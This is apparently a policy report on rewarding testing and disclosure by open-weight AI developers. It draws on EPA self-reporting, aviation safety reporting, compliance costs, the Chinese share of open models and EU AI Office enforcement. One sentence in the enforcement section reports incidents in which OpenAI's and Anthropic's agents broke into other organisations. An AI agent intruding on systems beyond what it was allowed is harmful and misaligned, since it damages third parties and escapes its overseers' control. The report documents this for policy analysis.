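Lowering the cost of disclosure also makes a developer more likely to disclose a bad result. If hiding a flaw has an expected cost of $200,000, as in the first example, a developer would rather hide it when disclosure costs $400,000 but disclose it when disclosure costs $40,000. A grant that doesn't also lower this cost could therefore pay for tests whose worst results stay secret.

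Authorities control only part of that $400,000, because they can waive a fine but can't stop customers from leaving. For a volunteer project with no customers and no fine to pay, most of the burden is retraining the model, so technical help is more useful than leniency.

A duty to test changes the calculation more directly, because an authority can easily see who has not submitted a test report. It would catch nearly everyone who skipped the test, so a fine of a little over $170,000 would be enough. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if a government could perfectly regulate testing. In practice it can't. American rules, for example, make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Similarly, a developer required to run a particular hacking test could still choose not to follow up a strange result in biology.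 Rewards are therefore most useful for testing beyond the legal minimum.

Two features of open models weaken the case for leaving disclosure voluntary. In Polinsky and Shavell's economic model, buyers suffer the harm and pay less for risky products. But the victims of a cyberattack did not choose the AI model the attacker used, and the developer of a free model can't charge more for making it safer. Good test results therefore earn an open developer less, so it has less reason to test voluntarily.

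The results also depend on who pays for harm. If firms are liable only for negligence, the comparison stays the same. If they must pay for all harm, even when they were careful, buyers are compensated and no longer need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules work equally well. But with open models, a victim may not be able to identify the model, and a volunteer group may have no money to pay.

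### Self-reporting to the US environmental agency

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded companies that report their own violations. According to the EPA, a fine usually has one part that punishes the violation and another that recovers what the company gained by it. Under its Audit Policy, the agency waives the entire punitive part if a company meets nine conditions, which include finding the problem through systematic checks, reporting it within 21 days and, in most cases, fixing it within 60. A company that meets every condition except systematic checking gets a 75% reduction in that part. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

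The agency can still recover the company's gains. It may waive this recovery when the amount is insignificant, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2025).

EPA (2021) counts more than 10,000 organisations that used the policy to disclose violations at nearly 28,000 facilities from 1995 to 2020. But more than half of the violations were failures to send authorities legally required reports on hazardous chemicals.

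Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed in the policy's early years with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Reporting and record-keeping accounted for 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17% of those the agency found. Before any reduction, the average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in the agency's own administrative cases. In one large case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures to tell authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Such disclosures have some value because firefighters need to know where the acid is, but the agency most wanted to find other kinds of violations.

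The structure of the fines may explain this. A company that reports itself still pays the part of the fine that recovers its gains from the violation. If reporting itself costs nothing, the company can expect to save money by reporting only when the punitive share of the fine is larger than its chance of escaping detection. With a 20% chance of detection, the punitive share has to exceed 80%. For GTE it was 98%, because the company had saved only $52,264 by not filing the paperwork. Companies save far more by not installing pollution controls, so they have less reason to report those violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation fully, and paperwork violations may also be cheaper to find.

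An AI authority could have the same problem. Suppose a developer gained $500,000 by releasing a model early without a required test, and the full fine is $1 million. If the authority waives the punitive half, confessing still costs the developer $530,000, including $30,000 in reporting costs. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine for staying quiet is only $200,000, so the developer doesn't confess. A larger discount would let it keep some of the gain, which would reward the violation. The authority could instead make confession worthwhile by raising the chance of detection above 53%. Open release may help raise that chance, though not for violations that leave no trace in the weights, such as an altered test report.

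As another remedy, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest reducing the fine whenever a company's own investigation helps the authority detect a violation, even if the company did not report it. Under this rule, keeping thorough test records would never increase an AI developer's fine.

### What happened to pollution

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations under the policy and committed to checking themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. An earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution at facilities with clean records, but no such evidence at facilities with more problematic records. Better-run companies may also be more willing to disclose. An authority that inspects self-reporters less often should therefore check their records first.

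American states went further than the federal agency. Some gave companies immunity from penalties, and some gave "privilege", which keeps a company's self-audit documents out of court. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government inspections, but sweeping immunity increased both. Other differences between the states may have affected these results, but they fit the earlier calculation, in which a developer with full immunity profited by breaking the rule and confessing.

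Privilege is harder to justify for AI, because a victim may need the developer's test records to prove what went wrong. The authority could make a narrower promise not to use voluntary test results to seek a punitive fine. Courts could still order the developer to hand over the results.

### Confidential reports in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System rewards individuals more than companies. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots.

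The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the reporting system and NASA has run it since 1976, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

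People have sent the system more than two million reports, and NASA has used them to warn about hazards such as confusing charts and procedures. The reports' effect on accidents is hard to measure. Airline flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved. The number of reports is not a measure of how common a hazard is either, because reporting is voluntary.

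A similar system for AI could take reports from laboratory engineers, clinic staff and people who modify models. It would have less to offer them, since few hold a licence that could be suspended. Confidentiality and protection from dismissal would probably matter more to them than protection from suspension.

A separate FAA disclosure programme for airlines shows what can go wrong. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 of its planes. The programme required the airline to have stopped the violation. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but Southwest kept flying the planes for days. The FAA later proposed a $10.2 million fine and settled for $7.5 million.

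Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot disable every copy. A reward for disclosure could still require the developer to stop distributing the flawed version immediately, warn hosts and users, and publish a corrected model by an agreed date. Without such a condition, a developer could disclose the flaw, receive the reward and leave the files online.

### Rewards available to AI developers

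| Reward | Developers it can reach | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced fine | Those that face a fine | Admitting a violation | Worth nothing to small developers that are exempt from fines |
| Protection from lawsuits | Those that a victim might sue | Testing or documenting to a set standard | May protect careless developers |
| Favourable treatment of EU code signatories | Developers of general-purpose models sold or published in the EU | Committing to a process | A company can sign without doing the work |
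| Public purchasing | Companies that sell to governments | Documentation before a sale | The money may go to a host instead of the developer |
| Grants and free computing | Any, including volunteers | Testing and fuller publication | Pays for some tests that would have happened anyway |
| Free government testing | Any, including volunteers | Submitting a model for testing | Leaves the developer with the cost of a bad result |

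Reduced fines would do little for community projects in the US, since California and New York already exempt smaller developers from fines for failing to report. The EPA's policy also suits large companies better, because its full discount requires systematic checks that they are more likely to have. The agency therefore has a separate policy that lets companies with 100 or fewer employees get the full discount without such checks and gives them longer to fix the violation. An AI authority that offered discounts could do the same, for example by accepting a shared public test from a small developer instead of an internal compliance programme.

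Protection from lawsuits is worth most to developers with money to lose. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing. This rewards companies for looking for problems, although the law covers a fairly narrow set of abuses. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the model's design specification. The protection would not cover reckless conduct.

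A safe harbour must exclude recklessness, but that may not be enough. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that whether mandatory disclosure or liability works better depends partly on whether the firm faces substantial liability for a customer's harm. A broad safe harbour removes that liability, so its conditions must give developers a reason to test and disclose. Publishing a model card would be a weak condition, because many cards contain only general warnings. For open weights, a better condition would be worst-case testing, with protection only for harms that the testing covered and the developer disclosed.

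The EU offers less protection but applies it more widely. Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that don't sign have to explain their own methods and can expect more questions from the Commission. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This could reward developers for promising to test rather than for testing. A developer that signed the code and then skipped the tests it describes should not get a smaller fine than one that never signed.

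Governments can also reward developers by making release more predictable. In July, Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the US government was working with leading laboratories on "voluntary standards" for cybersecurity. A developer that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a model's release. That is valuable to a closed laboratory that has just waited months for permission, but much less so to open developers while the White House exempts their models from review.

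Governments can also reward testing and disclosure by buying AI services only from companies whose models have a published risk assessment. With open models, though, the agency often pays a cloud company to run the model, and the developer receives nothing. The contract could require the cloud company to pay for an assessment if none exists, or to help pay for the one it relies on.

Volunteers and nonprofits would benefit most from direct support. A $70,000 grant for each of the roughly 28 new families of open-weight models a year would cost just under $2 million annually. If half of those developers would have tested anyway, each additional test would cost $140,000, so it makes sense to limit grants to projects that could not pay for testing themselves. The grant should not depend on the result, because paying only for clean results would encourage weak tests, and paying for each flaw would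 encourage trivial reports like those the EPA received.

Free testing by a government institute removes the $50,000 cost in the earlier example but leaves $12,000 in expected disclosure costs. A developer that cared only about money would still decline. The institute could also offer something the developer wants, such as engineers to help fix whatever the test finds.

A public funder that offers free computing can set conditions before training starts, when a developer can still filter the data. It can also support openness that the market rarely provides. None of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The same report describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. A funder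 could require similar openness and a published risk assessment, and check the developer's compute figures against the supercomputer's records.

### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The leading AI laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposed a condition for this protection. A laboratory that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

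The proposal responds to the popularity of Chinese open models. American companies release open weights irregularly, so programmers cannot plan around the next release. Regular releases would give them an American alternative, and competition among the companies that host the models would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

The laboratories' legal concern has a basis in Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Lawfare explains, courts treat price fixing as automatically illegal but usually weigh the benefits and harms of other agreements. Working together on unreleased models may carry more legal uncertainty than simpler cooperation, and an agreement to pause development would be a hard case. Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial joint safety testing. *Antitrust Uncertainty and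 AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to remove that deterrent.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. Companies that meet to discuss security could also agree to slow their releases or divide up customers. Cooperation against distillation is especially sensitive, because a shared list of suspected copiers could cut a small developer off from every major model at once. Any protection should therefore cover only named security purposes and require records that antitrust officials can inspect.

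The bargain works only if the protection is worth more to a laboratory than the sales it would lose. Suppose cooperating without protection carries a 1% chance each year of an antitrust case costing $1 billion. The protection is worth about $10 million a year, which is very little to a company with billions in revenue. A laboratory might refuse the deal, or satisfy it with models too weak to compete with its paid ones. If Congress passed an unconditional exemption, laboratories would have no reason to accept the bargain.

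*Position (2025)* avoids this problem by proposing that the law require frontier laboratories to publish small "analog" models that resemble their large ones. A requirement does not depend on what the laboratories want, but it gives up the main political advantage of the Manhattan Institute's approach, voluntary participation.

Evaluation is the strongest part of the bargain, but also the part most likely to come under pressure. If a laboratory lost its protection whenever a model failed, both the laboratory and its evaluator would have a reason to weaken the test. A laboratory that honestly reports a failure should therefore keep its protection for a fixed period and offer a safer model later. The evaluation should also include worst-case testing.

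The reward would go only to companies large enough to worry about antitrust law. A nonprofit that already publishes and tests its models would gain only the chance to build on weights that others released. Legislators who want such projects to test more would still need to give them grants, computing power or engineers.

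## What the duties cost community projects, and whether they reach developers abroad

Critics of new AI duties often predict that small open-source projects will close because they can't afford to comply, and that users will move to models from countries without such duties. Both are plausible, but little direct evidence supports either.

### Whom the cost estimates describe

The best-known estimates of compliance costs describe companies that sell products.

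| Law | Estimate | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (European Commission's 2021 proposal) | €6,000–7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification | Companies that sell high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act (2021 study for the Commission) | €193,000–330,000 to set up a quality management system, then €71,400 a year | The same companies, if they have no such system yet |
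| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2022 impact assessment) | Up to €29 billion in total, in a market with a turnover of about €1.5 trillion | Manufacturers of software and connected devices |

The AI Act figures predate the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations. People also disagree about how the figures apply to the companies they do cover. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, argued in 2021 that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Members of the original study's team replied that a figure that high applied only to a company with no quality system.

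The Commission estimated that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act would cost about 2% of turnover, and that the law would reduce the cost of security incidents by €180–290 billion a year. But legislators created the lighter role of steward after the Commission made this estimate, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to what a volunteer foundation would spend. Complying mainly takes up stewards' time, including time to learn the rules. In a 2025 Linux Foundation survey, 62% of respondents had little or no familiarity with the Act.

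The California legislature's fiscal analyses of SB 53 cover the cost to state agencies, not to developers. A rough calculation suggests the burden on developers is small. A training run large enough for the law to apply costs about $140 million at the prices assumed earlier. A developer that hired ten people at $200,000 a year to comply would add about 1.4% to that cost.

None of these estimates fits the nonprofit in the earlier examples, which has to write only a copyright policy and a training-data summary under the EU AI Act.

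### Fixed costs and costs that grow

Finding out whether the law applies, writing the required policies and learning how to file a report cost much the same for every project. Other costs grow with the project, since more training data takes more filtering and a popular model attracts more flaw reports.

Fixed costs burden small projects most. If legal advice and the required documents cost $50,000, that is 0.3% of what the company in the earlier examples spent on its final training run, 3% of what the nonprofit spent and 42% of what the volunteers spent. The volunteers would probably be exempt, but they might still need advice to be sure.

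The cost of that uncertainty can add up. The number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, or about 76,000 a month. If someone spent an hour checking the rules for each new model, at $50 an hour, the cost would be about $45 million a year. The true figure would be lower because many people upload several models, but nearly all of that time would be spent on models that no frontier law is meant to cover. An exemption that volunteers can quickly understand is therefore more useful than a generous one that they need a lawyer to interpret.

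Standard forms and the shared tests described earlier also reduce the work that every project must do to comply, whatever its size. Tying fines and fees to revenue does not reduce this work, since a volunteer has already done it before any fine or fee is due.

### Projects that withdrew or blocked a region

There are several documented cases of AI developers and hosts withdrawing from a region, but most involve companies and older laws.

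In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main concern was privacy law on the use of Europeans' data for training. Later Llama licences did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use these models, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. The text-only models remained available.

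Tencent's licence for its open-weight video model HunyuanVideo does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Tencent gives no reason in the licence, so the clause does not show which law led to the exclusion. Such a clause does not stop anyone from downloading the files. As described earlier, a European company that ignores an exclusion and builds the model into a product can become responsible for the EU duties itself.

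Civitai, a host for image models, blocked British users in July 2025 because of the UK's Online Safety Act, which requires websites to assess risks and check ages. Civitai said a team of its size could not manage the requirements. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the usual prediction, since fixed costs drove a small organisation out of a market. But Civitai's users had also made many sexual images, and the law was written for that kind of service.

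In 2023 a website took down Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, after a Danish anti-piracy group complained of copyright infringement. Books3 had been part of the Pile, the training dataset of the community project EleutherAI.

It is hard to find a clear example of a volunteer AI project that closed because of the AI Act, SB 53 or the Cyber Resilience Act. That is some evidence against the strongest predictions of harm, but the laws are new, and people who decide not to start a project rarely announce it.

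### What happened to apps after the EU's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful comparison because economists have measured how many products disappeared. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run.

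The long-run loss is large because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. If half as many people build them, there will be fewer successes as well as fewer failures. The same reasoning applies to AI models, since a small share of uploads accounts for nearly all downloads.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors shortly after GDPR took effect. Websites tended to drop smaller vendors, so the vendor market became more concentrated.

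The comparison probably overstates what AI duties would do. GDPR applies to apps of any size that handle Europeans' personal data, whereas the frontier laws exempt nearly all community projects. Many apps also earned money from the data GDPR restricted. Google was tightening its own store rules in the same years, which makes GDPR's effect harder to isolate. The study also measured what consumers lost in apps, but not the value of the privacy they gained.

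Published AI models also remain available after their developers quit, whereas an app disappears when its owner stops maintaining it. The number of models on a host would therefore not fall even if half the developers quit, so a regulator looking for a similar loss in AI has to count new releases.

### What open software and open models are worth

The benefits at stake could be very large. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that writing the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4.15 billion, and that the cost would be about $8.8 trillion if every company that uses the software had to write its own version. The second figure measures how much work sharing saves, and no plausible AI rule would eliminate all of those savings.

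They also found that about 5% of the programmers created 96% of the value, which matters more for people writing rules. A rule could therefore drive away thousands of occasional contributors with little economic effect, or do serious damage by exhausting a few dozen maintainers.

The best estimate for open models comes from Nagle and Daniel Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), which found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average but still handled 80% of use. If customers had switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and at least as good, they would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025. Most of that saving was not made, so the figure measures the potential value of open models more than their value at the time.

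Individual companies report large savings. According to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it replaced Anthropic's Claude with DeepSeek-V4, and the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. Companies that saved little are less likely to publicise it, so these figures are not typical.

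The use of open-source AI is easier to measure than its value. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, and more than 30% of the 500 largest American companies had verified accounts there (Hugging Face, 2026). Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers adapt large companies' models to run on ordinary machines, so duties on people who modify models could affect far more users than the developers' small budgets suggest.

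### How much of the market is Chinese

Estimates of the Chinese share of open models range from 17% to over 70%, depending on what people count.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads from Hugging Face, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Downloads of popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Downloads of about 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |
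| New modified versions of those models, February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% | Most of the rest |

The first row, from The Decoder, includes old models and the many models whose makers have no clear nationality. Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads to such makers, who are individuals and dispersed groups. The second row, from The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, leaves out most of the older models, so it better reflects what developers are choosing now.

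The other rows come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which considered only models from organisations in the US, China and Europe. Its last measure uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models. The data show which models people actually run, but OpenRouter's customers are not typical, and the data cover only the ten most used open models each month.

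Download counts have other weaknesses. An automated test may download the same small model hundreds of times, while a bank may download a model once and run it for a year. Companies' own counts can also be higher than outside counts. Alibaba told Fortune that its Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February, which would be about 920 million in six months at that rate. Growth in downloads, the inclusion of other hosting sites and a wider range of models could explain the difference, but a regulator should not combine the two counts.

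China still leads on every measure. Counting models by nationality understates its lead, because most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. Many had only been converted to another format or adapted to particular chips.

### Whether duties at home move users abroad

Domestic duties do not appear to have caused this shift, because it happened before they took effect. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, by Lambert and Brand's count. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply that August, and its power to fine developers began a year later. California's law did not take effect until 2026, and the US government has never required developers to test open models before release.

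Europe's decline also began too early for the duties to have caused it. European models accounted for 58% of new modified versions in January 2024 and 4% in February 2026. Most of that fall came from one company, Mistral, whose early models became less popular after Meta and Alibaba released better ones. Some developers may have held back because they expected regulation, but the figures don't show this.

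Price and quality explain the shift better. The Manhattan Institute attributes Chinese models' success largely to price and to American developers' irregular releases. A November investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor.

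American open models also do well when they are released. Lambert and Brand compared models' downloads with those of popular models of similar size and age. By that measure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super were downloaded 17 to 20 times as often as expected, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 were downloaded far less often than expected.

This evidence does not prove that future duties would be harmless, because no large country has yet imposed heavy ones on open developers. Delay is more likely than paperwork to drive users away. According to Hugging Face, people engage with a new open model for about six weeks on average, so a three-month wait for permission may leave a model out of date, while a two-week test would do much less damage.

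Losing access to a model can lead users to switch. In June 2026, US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide. Huxiu, citing the Financial Times, reports that this changed how European companies thought about depending on American suppliers. A downloaded model cannot be suddenly taken offline in this way. The episode involved a closed model and a sudden cutoff, so it is better evidence against abrupt restrictions than against testing duties.

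### Where a law can reach a foreign model

A model file does not pass through customs, so a legislator has to find an organisation within the law's reach that handles it.

| Organisation | Duties that can work | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer with local customers or assets | Testing, documentation, answering questions, fines | Developers with no local business |
| Host | Recording origins, showing test results, removing files | Other hosts and private copies |
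| Cloud company that offers the model as a service | Checking for a risk assessment before offering it | Customers who load the files themselves |
| Deployer | Recording which model it uses, testing it, limiting its access | Criminals and private users |

Cloud companies are few, but they could still be a useful point of control. As the Manhattan Institute explains, anyone with servers can offer a Chinese model, and American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI do. A law could require cloud companies to have a test report for any model above a set capability, wherever it was developed. If the developer refused to supply one, the cloud company could pay for the test, since it already has the weights.

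Deployers can meet duties that protect their own customers and systems. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that the agencies are evaluating the models on secure infrastructure, and stresses that a model run locally still needs testing and access controls. Local use keeps data away from the developer, but it does not make the model's output reliable or its code secure.

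The House committees found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to trace, because people can adapt and rename a model before building it into a product. One group of their recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". A deployer could record each model's name, origin and file hash in a few minutes if its suppliers passed the information on. Keeping this record would be one of the least burdensome duties in the chain, and it would apply equally to foreign and domestic models.

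Deployment rules will not stop an attacker. The House committees describe breaches at several South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks could have followed every rule about the models they used and still been attacked.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The EU has the strongest formal powers over foreign developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing severity, starting with demands for documents and information. The AI Office prefers to talk to developers first, according to the European Commission. If talks fail, it can also evaluate the model, require changes and impose fines. In serious cases, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the law firm WSGR notes.

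Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. The channel for these companies could be especially useful for open models, whose developers often know little about problems that arise later.

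The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number above 30 and describes two sets of questions, one about safety and one about copyright. The copyright questions went particularly to developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a training-data summary. Open developers must publish that summary too, so some of them may have received these questions.

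The Commission did not identify the recipients when Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the requests. The two that have since become public are OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says the questions concerned the summer's incidents, in which the companies' agents broke into other organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The requests to these two companies do not show how the office would treat an open-weight developer in China.

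A Chinese developer that refused to answer could be fined for the refusal alone, according to The Next Web. The fine would probably be easier to collect from Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe and has business to lose there, than from a laboratory that only publishes files and may have no European office or income.

The office has an advantage with open models because it can download the weights and start testing the same day. By contrast, The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed. The office's main limit is staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

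A recall is the weakest of the powers here because it does not affect existing copies. For example, in January 2025, after DeepSeek told Italy's data-protection authority that European law did not apply to it, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Its app also disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the weights and run them without sending data to the company. That removed the authority's main concern, but it would not have helped if the model itself had been dangerous.

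Some Chinese developers have also stayed out of Europe's voluntary arrangements. Huxiu found no Chinese model laboratory among about 190 signatories to the EU code on labelling AI-generated content, although Lenovo had signed. Declining to sign does not break the law, and this code is separate from the one for general-purpose models.

### What a ban on open weights would involve

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers also ask what a ban on open weights would look like and how it would affect countries' digital sovereignty. The answers depend on what the government bans.

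The narrowest ban covers only the government's own use. In early 2025, Australia and several American states barred DeepSeek's products from official devices. A government can easily enforce such a rule because it controls the devices, but the rule protects only the government.

A ban on commercial use or hosting reaches further. In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy argues that such a ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them less attractive, and rejects the objection that only criminals would have them. This is probably right about ordinary companies, which would not risk a fine to save money on computing, but it is less convincing about a skilled attacker, who needs only one copy. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 27 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Hardware is a real obstacle for the largest models, though a cloud company that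 only rents out a server may not know which files its customer has loaded.

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes putting Chinese models through the same mandatory safety tests as any others and banning only those that fail.

Banning downloads would be the hardest option to defend in an American court. The emergency law that presidents use for trade sanctions does not let them block imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Congress later passed a law aimed at TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025, so legislation would be safer in court than an executive order. A federal appeals court has also held that source code is protected speech, and a court would have to decide whether model weights are too.

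Existing export controls are not a substitute for these duties. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it. The listing did not stop Hugging Face from using Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Khawam's advice to look for the right chokepoints therefore points towards chips, cloud services and sales, where a government can still deny developers or users something they need.

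A ban would also be expensive to reverse or to impose late. The House committees compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to help remove from American networks. The committees expect models to be harder to trace than equipment. This is a good reason to keep records now, but it does not show that every Chinese model is dangerous. Countries without a frontier laboratory could also become dependent on a few foreign companies' closed models if they banned foreign open ones.

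### China's own guidance

Foreign governments would have less need to control Chinese models if China imposed similar duties. But China's binding rules for generative AI apply mainly to services offered to the public in China, so a developer that only publishes model weights for users abroad largely falls outside them.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has issued guidance that comes closer. According to Tse and colleagues, it recommends that open-source developers and communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who has which security obligations. These subjects overlap with the duties that Western legislators are considering, and foreign officials can ask Chinese developers about them. But the guidance is voluntary and includes no test that a model must pass before release.

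Tse and colleagues' own framework is more specific, and Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes act on safety concerns. Their framework also acknowledges that anyone who runs an open model can remove the labelling that both China and Europe require on some AI-generated content.

Chinese policy could reduce foreign use for other reasons. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open weights. These would conflict with a State Council directive, quoted by the House committees, to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". If Beijing restricted exports, foreigners would keep the models they already had but lose access to new ones. Huxiu adds that a laboratory trying to satisfy European rules might then come into conflict with Chinese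 ones.

### Figures a regulator should track

A regulator can find out whether either prediction is coming true, but only if it starts counting before a rule takes effect.

| Figure | Starting point | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| New releases | About 28 new families of open-weight models a year; about 76,000 new models a month on Hugging Face | A fall among covered projects but not among exempt ones |
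| Contributors | Independent developers account for 39% of downloads | Experienced maintainers leaving, even if the total is steady |
| Regional blocking | Exclusions in some Meta and Tencent licences | More exclusions among widely used models |
| Reports received | California's first yearly totals are due from January 2027 | No reports about open models, or more than anyone can read |
| Foreign share | China has 17% to 73%, depending on the measure | A jump soon after a duty begins |

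The number of new model families is too small to reveal a modest effect. If 28 appear in a typical year, chance alone could easily produce 22 or 34. The number of all new models is large enough, but most of them are hardly ever used. The number of new models that pass 200 downloads would be a better measure. About 14% of existing models have passed that mark. If the same share of new models did, there would be roughly 11,000 a month, enough to detect a change of a few per cent.

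A regulator should be similarly careful with contributor numbers, because a few people create most of the value in open-source software. It should follow the maintainers of the most widely used projects, ask them how many hours they spend on compliance, and ask those who leave why they left. The data on hours would begin to fill the gap in the cost estimates.

The regulator can easily measure regional blocking by reading the licences of the 500 most downloaded models twice a year and trying to download them from inside the region. It should record any reason the developer gives, because blocks prompted by privacy, copyright and AI duties need different remedies.

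The number of reports received depends partly on how hard people look, so it is useful only alongside a count of how many led to a fix, a warning or some other action.

The regulator has to choose one definition of the foreign share and keep it. Lambert and Brand classify a model by the headquarters of the organisation that released it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) assigns most modified versions to the country of the original model. A version of Qwen modified and released by an American organisation is therefore American by the first method and Chinese by the second. The first method is more useful for determining whom a law can reach, and the second for measuring dependence on foreign developers. Hugging Face already publishes much of the raw data every few months, most recently in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026),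 so a regulator could produce both figures at little cost.
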